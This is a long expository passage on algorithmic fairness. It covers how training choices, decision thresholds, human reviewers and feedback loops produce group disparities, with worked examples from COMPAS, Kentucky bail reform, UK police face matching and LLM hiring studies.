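Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured a related effect in data with groups of equal size. They trained one model on each group separately and another on both together. For example, if the separate models classify 90% of group A and 80% of group B correctly, the gap is 10 points. If the joint model classifies 89% and 77% correctly, the gap is 12 points, and the *amplification factor* is 12/10 = 1.2. A factor above 1 means that joint training widened the gap beyond what the difference in difficulty between the groups would produce alone.

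In experiments with ordinary pictures sorted into artificial groups, the factor for ResNet-18, a widely used network, peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early made the disparity worse. The factor also depended on the choice of network, averaging 1.19 across many pairs of groups for ResNet-18 and 0.84 for LeNet, an older and simpler network. But LeNet's overall accuracy was poor, and a model that does badly on every group has less room for a gap between them.

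Recent work supports the idea that models learn simple patterns first. *Position* reviews 2025 studies in which language models learned the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Those studies did not measure how the order of learning affects groups of people, so the evidence for Bell and Sagun's link between early stopping and disparity is much narrower.

### The loss function

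Developers call the formula for the objective the *loss function*. The usual one averages over all records, so a group's errors count in proportion to its size. Suppose a dataset contains 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and a developer has to choose between two models:

| Model | Errors in A | Errors in B | Average over people | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
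| Second | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 10% |

On the same data, the first model scores better if the objective averages over people, and the second scores better if it averages over groups.

A defender of data governance can correctly reply that the developer could get the second result by copying each record from group B nine times. For simple averages, changing the loss and balancing the data differ only in who does the work. Other objectives have no equivalent in the data. Bell and Sagun added a penalty for outputs that changed too sharply with the model's inputs, and the amplification factor fell below 1 at every setting they tried. The adversarial training that reduced leakage of gender from photographs also worked by changing the objective.

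### Equally accurate models with different effects

Even two models with the same design and objective can treat groups differently. *Model multiplicity* means that many models fit the same data about equally well but disagree about individuals. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and half of each group are suitable:

| Model | Men selected | Women selected | Mistakes about men | Mistakes about women | Accuracy |
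|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 suitable, 20 unsuitable | 30 suitable | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| Second | 40 suitable, 10 unsuitable | 40 suitable, 10 unsuitable | 20 | 20 | 80% |

One model selects 70 men and 30 women, while another selects 50 of each. A company that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either, even if it checks accuracy separately for men and women.

Chance can affect how fair a model is, even when the data are fixed. Training normally starts from random numbers and goes through the records in random order. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small network 50 times on the same census data to predict income. They measured the gap between men and women as the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates. The gap varied widely from run to run, while overall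 performance stayed fairly stable.

The order of the records caused most of this variation. The spread shrank sharply when the researchers fixed the order and changed only the starting numbers, but stayed as large as before when they changed only the order. The records a model sees last influence it strongly, and predictions for under-represented groups are the least stable. Ganesh and colleagues found that carefully ordering the records in a single pass through the data could improve fairness about as much as established correction methods. A dishonest developer could also choose an order that widens the gap between groups.

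The order in which records are used in training can affect a model's bias, which limits what an audit of one model proves. A company that trains 50 versions and publishes results for the fairest may have been lucky, and the bias could return at the next routine retraining. Standard documentation of a dataset would not reveal this, since it describes the records and not their order in training.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

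Multiplicity can also give companies an opportunity to reduce discrimination without losing accuracy. In US disparate impact cases, a company can defend a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can then propose an alternative that serves the need equally well and does less harm. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a company can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy, although finding the *least* discriminatory one is difficult. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that having this choice may make developers responsible for justifying the model they pick.

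Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) examine the limits of this search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* Group sizes and base rates restrict which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible, but a model with a smaller disparity exists in most reasonable settings. Finding one is NP-hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every case, though they think this will rarely matter in practice. In some of their tests, randomly generating alternative models reduced disparity on new data, sometimes without making the model less useful.

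Proving that an alternative is better is harder. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot fully measure a model's accuracy on new applicants. If a court therefore measured accuracy on the old records and disparity on the new applicants, a rule could score perfectly on both by approving exactly the people who repaid in the old records and every new applicant, yet no lender could use it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone cannot define a valid alternative and that courts also need a standard of reasonableness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a better alternative exists, which at least separates a real improvement from a chance result in limited data.

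An investigation of the lender Upstart shows the practical difficulties of searching for a less discriminatory model. Upstart agreed to the investigation in 2020 with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax, and Black, Naidu and others describe it in Black and Stoyanovich's collection. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They then trained models on many combinations of features and compared the results, avoiding methods that use race to adjust a model because these might be unlawful. They found a less discriminatory model, but it was also less accurate, and it was unclear whether the law would count it as equivalent to Upstart's. The search took so long that Upstart had updated its own model by the end.

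### Language models after pretraining

Chatbots are developed further after *pretraining*, the initial next-word training on a huge collection of text. In *instruction tuning*, developers train the model on example requests with suitable answers. In *preference training*, they use data on which answers are preferred to make similar answers more likely. Finally, companies that use the model write *prompts*, instructions that accompany each request and leave the model unchanged. Instruction tuning and preference training use datasets that an organisation can govern, but a company using the model may write a new prompt long after any data audit.

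Tuning can train a model to reject prejudice when asked about it directly while leaving biased associations in place. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) tested eight models that developers had trained to follow human values, using a version of the Implicit Association Test in which the models matched words with names or groups. Models that passed explicit tests of bias still made stereotyped pairings involving race, gender, religion and health. Earlier experiments found the same mismatch between models' statements about African Americans and their responses to African American English.

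Prompts can produce bias without any change to the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked commercial and open models to decide which job applicants to interview. In simple scenarios, an instruction not to discriminate removed differences by race and sex. When the prompt also included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring black over white candidates and women over men. Each model's training data was the same in both scenarios, so the added details caused the bias to appear.

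Researchers have traced bias to both pretraining and tuning. *Position* cites 2025 work suggesting that bias from pretraining persists through later tuning, and notes that preference training can either reduce bias or add the biases of the people who compare answers. *Bias in the Machine?* cites research by Degelin and colleagues in which further training reproduced and intensified bias. In the comparison of Llama 3 before and after alignment, stereotyped answers to indirect questions also became more common.

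A late correction may also change only what users see. According to *Position*, when DALL·E 2 produced mostly images of white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. This made the images more diverse without changing the model's associations.

### How much imbalance in the data explains

Defenders of the data explanation can argue that training choices mostly magnify existing imbalances. Blond men were rare in the pruning experiment, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had removed more than 90% of the eights. Ganesh and colleagues found that predictions varied most for under-represented groups. Bell and Sagun also mention a 2022 study by Hall and others that found no bias amplification when group and outcome were unrelated in the data. Bell and Sagun consider this unsurprising, because the measure of amplification multiplies an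 existing link between the two.

This reply applies to much of the evidence on compression and privacy, but an imbalance can be necessary for a disparity without determining its size. With the same 500 eights, the difference in accuracy between twos and eights was 2 percentage points without privacy protection and 21 with it. Either restoring the missing eights or dropping the protection would have removed most of the 21-point difference, so it makes little sense to call it purely a data problem or purely a training problem.

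Other results don't fit this reply well. Demelius and colleagues cite research in which privacy protection hurt even over-represented groups when their data were more complex. Bell and Sagun tested age recognition on photographs that had equal numbers of people in each racial category, with ages matched across categories. ResNet-18 was still less accurate for faces labelled black than for most other groups, and training on all groups together generally widened those gaps.

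Which photographs are more difficult depends partly on the model, though data defects such as poor lighting or image quality may also contribute. When Bell and Sagun compared pairs of picture categories, a simple measure of how far apart the categories were in the data explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. An auditor would have had to train the model to find out which group needed help.

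Adding more photographs nevertheless narrowed the gaps substantially. The additions made faces labelled black about 1.6 times as numerous as those of any other group. Giving the existing photographs double weight helped less. An auditor who required equal numbers from each group would have rejected the dataset that worked better.

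## One set of scores, several verdicts on fairness

Amsterdam judged Smart Check by how often it wrongly flagged people in each group, while the investigators of Upstart compared approval rates. A model can do well on one of these fairness measures and badly on the other even when its data contain no errors. Some combinations of measures are mathematically impossible to satisfy unless the groups have the same *base rate*, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true.

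### Four measures for one lender

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. As a trial, it uses a model to score 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, lends to all of them and correctly records who defaults. The base rate of default is 50% in group A (500 people) and 20% in group B (200 people). The model would have refused 500 people in A, of whom 350 defaulted, and 200 in B, of whom 140 defaulted.

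*G* is a person's group, *Y* = 1 means a default and *D* = 1 means a refusal. The vertical bar in the formulas means "among".

- *Demographic parity* requires the bank to refuse the same share of each group, Pr(*D* = 1 | *G*). The model would refuse 50% of A and 20% of B.
- *Equal error rates* require two shares to match. The true positive rate (TPR), Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G*), is the share of defaulters whom the bank refuses, which is 70% in both groups. The false positive rate (FPR), Pr(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G*), is the share of reliable borrowers whom it refuses. That is 150 of 500 in A, or 30%, and 60 of 800 in B, or 7.5%.
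- *Equal predictive value* requires refusals to be right equally often. The positive predictive value (PPV), Pr(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G*), is 70% in both groups.
- *Calibration* concerns the score *ŷ* instead of the decision. It requires Pr(*Y* = 1 | *ŷ* = *s*, *G*) = *s* for every score *s*, so that among people with a score of 0.3, 30% default in either group.

The bank can truthfully say that a refusal is equally reliable for both groups, but a customer in group A would also be right to object that borrowers who would repay are four times as likely to be refused in A as in B.

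### Why the measures conflict

The false positive rate follows from the other quantities. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, *Np* people default and the model correctly refuses TPR × *Np* of them. Since these make up a share PPV of all refusals, the total number of refusals is TPR × *Np* / PPV, and a share 1 − PPV of that total is mistaken. Dividing the mistaken refusals by the *N*(1 − *p*) reliable borrowers gives

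FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This is 1 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 30% for group A and 0.25 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 7.5% for group B.

The bank could match the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If it raised the false positive rate in B to 30% and still caught 70% of defaulters there, it would refuse 240 reliable borrowers along with 140 defaulters, and only 37% of its refusals in B would be right. If it lowered the rate in A to 7.5% and kept the predictive value at 70%, it would catch only 17.5% of A's defaulters.

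Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) gives the general result. When base rates differ between two groups and a yes-or-no prediction has the same positive predictive value in both, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. An exception is possible if the model makes no false positives, because its positive predictive value is then 1 and its false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate.

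Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score among people who have the outcome is the same in both groups, and the average score among people who do not have it is also the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

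A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. If defaulters have an average score of *y* and reliable borrowers one of *x*, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and therefore

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

If *y* is 0.7 in both groups, *x* has to be 0.3 in A and 0.075 in B. When base rates differ, *x* and *y* can both be equal across the groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means that every defaulter scores 1 and every reliable borrower scores 0. Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

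Neither proof assumes any error in the data. Correcting distorted records might change the base rates, but the conflict remains if the corrected rates still differ.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of new charges over the next two years. The false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan (2025) observes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that, to the public, these figures "seemed to speak for themselves".

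| Broward County, scores of 5 or more counted as higher risk | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher risk among those not charged again (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Lower risk among those charged again | 28% | 48% |
| Charged again among those at higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered that the scores were fair because a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be correct for either group. The table supports both sides' claims. Given base rates of 51% and 39% and similar predictive values, COMPAS could have produced equal false positive rates only with very different true positive rates. Both sides' arithmetic was correct, although new charges have the same flaws as arrest records.

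### The threshold as a separate choice

These percentages would have been different if ProPublica had counted only scores of 8 or more as higher risk, even though every defendant's score would have been the same. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more missed cases.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the bank loses $1,000 in profit when it refuses a reliable borrower and $4,000 when a borrower defaults. With calibrated scores, refusing someone whose risk of default is *s* pays off if 4,000*s* > 1,000(1 − *s*), or *s* > 0.2. If a default cost $9,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1. The data can help estimate the bank's losses, but somebody has to decide whether the refused borrower's losses count too.

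The bank could also equalise false positive rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. But if it refused borrowers in A with a risk above 50% and borrowers in B with a risk above 30%, it would refuse a borrower in B with a 40% risk and lend to an equally risky borrower in A.

### British police face matching

British police use Cognitec software to search the Police National Database for faces from sources such as CCTV and phones. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database holds about 19 million custody photos, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month. The software scores how similar two faces are and lists the closest matches. Police can set a minimum score, or threshold, and the software then leaves out any match that scores below it.

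On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of this software, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them adults from agencies for actors and extras, and about 180,000 custody pictures. The custody pictures included about 30,000 of each sex from each of three ethnic groups, so none of these groups was scarce in the database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

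With no threshold, the correct person came top in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, a search for somebody who is *not* in the database also returns candidates, all of them wrong. The results by ethnic group depended on the setting:

| Threshold | Person found: Asian | Black | White | False match: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
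| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At 0.90 the software has the same false match rate for all three groups but finds people in some groups more often than in others. At 0.80 it finds people in all three groups about equally often, but nearly all the false matches occur in searches for Asian and black people.

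The size of a gap also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.80, false matches occurred in 9.9% of searches for black women and 0.1% of those for white women, a ratio of about 99. At 0.70, the figures were 71.6% and 14.9%, so the ratio fell to about 5 while the difference grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio of 99 is also imprecise, because 0.1% of the searches for white women amounts to about one false match.

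A false match harms somebody already in the database, who may become a suspect. Who that is depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated that at 0.70, if searches followed the pattern of arrests, black women would make up 9% of the false top candidates, though they account for about 1% of arrests in the groups it tested. White men, with 69% of arrests, would make up 29%. If police searched for all six groups equally often, the share for black women would be 37%. The laboratory notes that the mix of searches can matter more than the algorithm's own bias.

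Police chiefs had known of the problem for over a year, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. After learning of the results in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing leads, and the council reversed the order a month later. The figures do not include how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, but the test pictures were generally clearer than CCTV images.

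The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office said that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches, and that it wrongly includes some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances". Several rows of the table would fit that description. The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had not known either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier.

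The Home Office had by then bought another algorithm that, it said, police could use at settings with no significant demographic variation, and it planned an operational test for early 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised compulsory independent testing for bias and said the new algorithm would be available to forces from 2027. It described the algorithm as "without bias", dropping the earlier qualification about settings. The same month, police inspectors found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

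"No significant variation" is also a weaker claim than "no bias". The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or of no consequence to the people affected. It judged the old software's differences in false matches at a setting of 0.85 too small to be significant, so the old software would also have passed on this measure at that setting. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* proposes that auditors calculate the smallest disparity they could detect in a group of a given size, because the test could miss a smaller one.

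### Which measure should count

Supporters of calibration argue that a given score should mean the same level of risk in every group. If a score of 0.3 meant a 30% risk in one group and a 15% risk in another, a careful lender would have a reason to take people's group into account. But calibration still permits crude treatment. A bank that scored all applicants at their group's average risk, say 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B, would be perfectly calibrated, yet with a threshold of 0.4 it would refuse everyone in A and no one in B.

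Requiring equal error rates prevents this and draws attention to the people harmed by mistakes, such as reliable borrowers who are refused loans. It doesn't guarantee a good model either. A bank that tossed a coin for each applicant would refuse about half the defaulters and half the reliable borrowers in each group, satisfying both equal error rates and demographic parity. Narayanan suspects that some hiring tools are little better than a coin toss. One tool that rated applicants from videos gave the same recording a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf.

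The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness. He imagines people in two rooms who each toss a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A predictor uses only that chance and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

Suppose room A has 12 people whose coins land heads 75% of the time and 8 whose coins land heads 12.5% of the time. Room B has 10 people whose coins land heads 60% of the time and 10 whose coins land heads 40% of the time. If everyone tosses once and the results match these chances, each room gets 10 heads and 10 tails.

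| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to toss heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads correctly predicted (TPR) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads (FPR) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that were right (PPV) | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The predictor violates demographic parity, equal error rates and equal predictive value, even though the base rates are equal. Yet it seems to treat everyone fairly, because it uses each person's true chance and not which room they are in. Of the measures Hedden considers, only calibration within groups remains a possible requirement of fairness.

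Eleonora Viganò and colleagues reply in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that the example concerns an unusual kind of prediction. The chance written on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a bank estimates a borrower's risk from how other, similar people behaved. They hold that this difference matters morally, so fairness may require a measure for borrowers that it does not require for coins. Their reply means that a conclusion about coins cannot simply be applied to loans, but it does not establish which measure a bank should meet.

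Narayanan considers equal error rates meaningful, but only as a diagnostic. He argues that a gap should prompt an investigation of the whole process, and that no measure should become a target. He asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, given that jailing people for crimes they might commit is contested. He also points out that employers use automated interviews mostly for low-paid jobs such as retail. Measures that compare applicants within a single system cannot show that the burden of these interviews falls mostly on people applying for low-paid work.

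Bias can still be reduced despite the impossibility results. Better face-matching software can come close to the exception for perfect prediction, because whether two photographs show the same person is a fixed fact. The bank can improve its predictions too. If it raised both PPV and TPR from 70% to 90%, its false positive rate would fall from 30% to 10% in A and from 7.5% to 2.5% in B. Reliable borrowers in A would still be refused four times as often as those in B, because that ratio comes from the base rates. As long as those rates differ and predictions remain imperfect, the bank has to choose which measure to satisfy, however clean its data is.

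## People and institutions that act on the outputs

A score affects people only when a judge, recruiter or caseworker acts on it. The premise that later stages add no unfairness must therefore also hold for these people and for the organisations that tell them how to use the score.

### Adding bias and adopting it

Suppose 100 black and 100 white defendants have the same low risk score, and a tool recommends releasing all of them. A judge overrules the tool for 30 of the black defendants and 10 of the white ones, so 70 black and 90 white defendants are released. The judge caused the whole difference, because the tool made the same recommendation for everyone. Now suppose the tool recommends releasing only 70 of the black defendants and 90 of the white ones, although the two groups are equally risky, and the judge always agrees. The difference now comes from the tool, and the judge puts it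 into effect without adding to it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how people can follow recommendations too readily (*automation bias*) or too rarely (*algorithm aversion*). Complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. Neither tendency is necessarily unfair to a particular group. For example, a judge who ignores every score treats people as fairly or unfairly as before.

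Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether people use risk scores unevenly by asking crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to estimate defendants' risk with or without a tool's prediction. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that workers with the tool's help were more likely to predict a higher risk for black defendants. The same paper notes that Dressel and Farid, who compared crowd workers' predictions with an algorithm's, did not find that race influenced people's judgement. Neither result shows what judges do, because crowd workers have no courtroom experience and don't answer to voters.

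### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond when an AI system favours one race. In this University of Washington experiment, 528 Americans chose job candidates in 1,526 scenarios. Each scenario described one of 16 jobs and included five men's résumés. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Names and membership of student or heritage groups indicated their race. The fifth man was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which a participant chose him.

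Participants had four minutes to choose three people. Anyone who chose only qualified candidates therefore had to take two from one group and one from the other.

The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control the bias. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the simulated system recommended candidates from only one group. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

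| AI advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was severe. Even those who rated the AI's advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates.

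Some participants took an implicit association test on race and status before choosing candidates. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Neither their test scores nor their hiring experience helped explain their choices.

The experiment probably made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so agreeing with the AI didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate, and each participant saw too few recommendations to notice a pattern. A recruiter who uses the same tool for months might notice one, but may not look for it if they spend only about a minute on each résumé, as these participants did.

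### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky's judges followed advice much less closely. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes how the state began scoring people awaiting trial in March 2011. For example, a pending case added seven points to a defendant's score and a previous violent conviction one. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk. Judges received the risk level but not the exact score.

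In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The method of scoring risk stayed the same, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Her control group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

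The recommendation raised the share of defendants without money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among black defendants. Before the law, black and white defendants at low or moderate risk had received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants were more likely to avoid money bail than black defendants with the same scores.

Albright also calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points, so an audit of the scores and recommendations would have missed about two-thirds of it.

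The Intercept (2020) described a 2019 study by Albright as showing that Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Albright attributes most of the difference to which judges followed the recommendation, rather than to prejudice in individual decisions. Once she allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points weaker for every additional 10 percentage points of black defendants among the judge's cases.

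Every judge could thus treat black and white defendants alike while the statewide gap grew. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime, and that elected judges in racially mixed areas may expect less of this protection.

The figures by race come from the 2024 version of the paper. Albright's 2025 version lowers the estimated overall effect on borderline cases from 50% to between 30% and 40%, because some judges may have ignored risk levels until the law made them mandatory. The 2025 version's outline has no section on race.

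The law also did much less to get people out of jail than its supporters might have expected. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, a study of more than a million criminal cases, found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Instead, it rose from 63% to 67%.

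### Reviewers who reduced disparities

Human review can also make decisions fairer. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research on an algorithm that Pennsylvania used to screen reports of child neglect. Staff who took the calls narrowed the algorithm's gap between black and white children by considering the whole case and allowing for the tool's limitations. But the paper also cites a study which found that Virginia judges sentenced black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score.

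*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection teams could see an algorithm's risk score for some children but not for others. Among children with below-median scores, racial disparities in later harm were smaller when teams had access to the tool than when they worked without it.

Narayanan cites a study in which 10% of judges predicted better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used information it lacked. Other judges override scores for moral reasons that a prediction of crime leaves out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. A reviewer probably needs such information or reasons to improve on a model, but the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had only a few similar résumés and little time.

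### Police patrols and crime records

Decisions based on a model's outputs can also change the data that developers later use to train or evaluate it, creating a *feedback loop*.

Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, but A has 60 recorded crimes and B has 40 because police used to patrol A more. Each month the city sends out 100 patrols, and each patrol records one crime wherever it goes. The city can divide patrols in proportion to the records or send all of them to the district with more records.

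| Month | Records in A and B, proportional patrols | A's share | Records in A and B, all patrols to one district | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 120 and 80 | 60% | 160 and 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 180 and 120 | 60% | 260 and 40 | 87% |
| 3 | 240 and 160 | 60% | 360 and 40 | 90% |

With proportional patrols, the original error never disappears. If the city instead sends patrols one at a time and picks the district at random, with A's chance equal to its share of the records, the expected share still stays the same. Let *s* be A's share of *n* records. A gains the next record with probability *s*, so its expected share is

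(*sn* + *s*) / (*n* + 1) = *s*.

The actual share varies by chance, and in about 19 out of 20 such cities it would settle between 50% and 70%. Collecting more records does not move it closer to the true 50%, because the records reflect where police go as well as where crime happens.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues studied random processes of this kind in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018) and showed that even a small real difference in crime can eventually draw nearly all patrols to one district. Reports from residents weaken the loop but do not necessarily stop it. In the example, suppose residents also report 50 crimes a month in each district while all patrols go to A. A then gains 150 records a month and B gains 50, so A's share of the records moves towards 75%.

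Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction that gives a discovered crime less weight if police were more likely to be in that district. A district where 60 patrols found 60 crimes then has the same estimated crime rate as one where 40 patrols found 40. The correction repairs the data, so good data governance could include it, but the city needs to know where it sent its patrols as well as which crimes they found.

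Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published predictive policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded drug crime mainly in some poorer and largely non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show what Oakland's police did.

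### Models trained on model outputs

Feedback loops can also form through the web. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers a company that repeatedly collects labelled photographs online and retrains its model on them. Some users label their photographs themselves, while others post the model's labels. Each round adds *m* examples with human labels and *k* with labels from the latest model.

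Suppose photographs of female health workers don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor, and two-thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A model that always assigns the more likely label will label all of them "nurse", which raises the share of nurses in the next dataset. If the model instead assigns "nurse" to a random two-thirds, the share stays stable, but the model makes more mistakes about individuals.

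Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how much bias can grow. Let δ be the largest expected difference between the bias in a model's outputs and the bias in its training data. If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, total amplification after any number of rounds is at most

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ.

If people supply one new label in five, the multiplier is 5, and a δ of 2 percentage points limits amplification to 10 points. If they supply half the labels, the limit is 4 points. If they supply none, the formula gives no limit.

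The researchers tested the formula on small pictures, half of them of dogs. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures it labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8% over 90 rounds. Its accuracy also improved as the dataset grew, so a company that monitored only accuracy would have seen no problem.

Gender was much less stable. The researchers used imSitu photographs of activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were women. About 70% of the original labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. With a δ of 20 points and a multiplier of 5, the formula allows amplification of 100 points, so it offers no protection. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time, or 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. Activities that started with mostly men became more male.

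After training, a developer chooses how a model generates text, and this choice also mattered. When a small language model chose words partly at random, the average number of quotation marks in its text rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Quotation marks are harmless, but they served as a simple measure of repetition.

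### AI-written applications

Employers now use language models to read applications that applicants wrote with language models. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models tend to choose résumés they generated over human-written ones, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% across major models. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

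This advantage goes to users of a product, so it becomes bias between groups only if some groups use that product less than others. An employer could also strengthen the preference by training its next screening model on its shortlists, since more of the successful examples would be AI-written.

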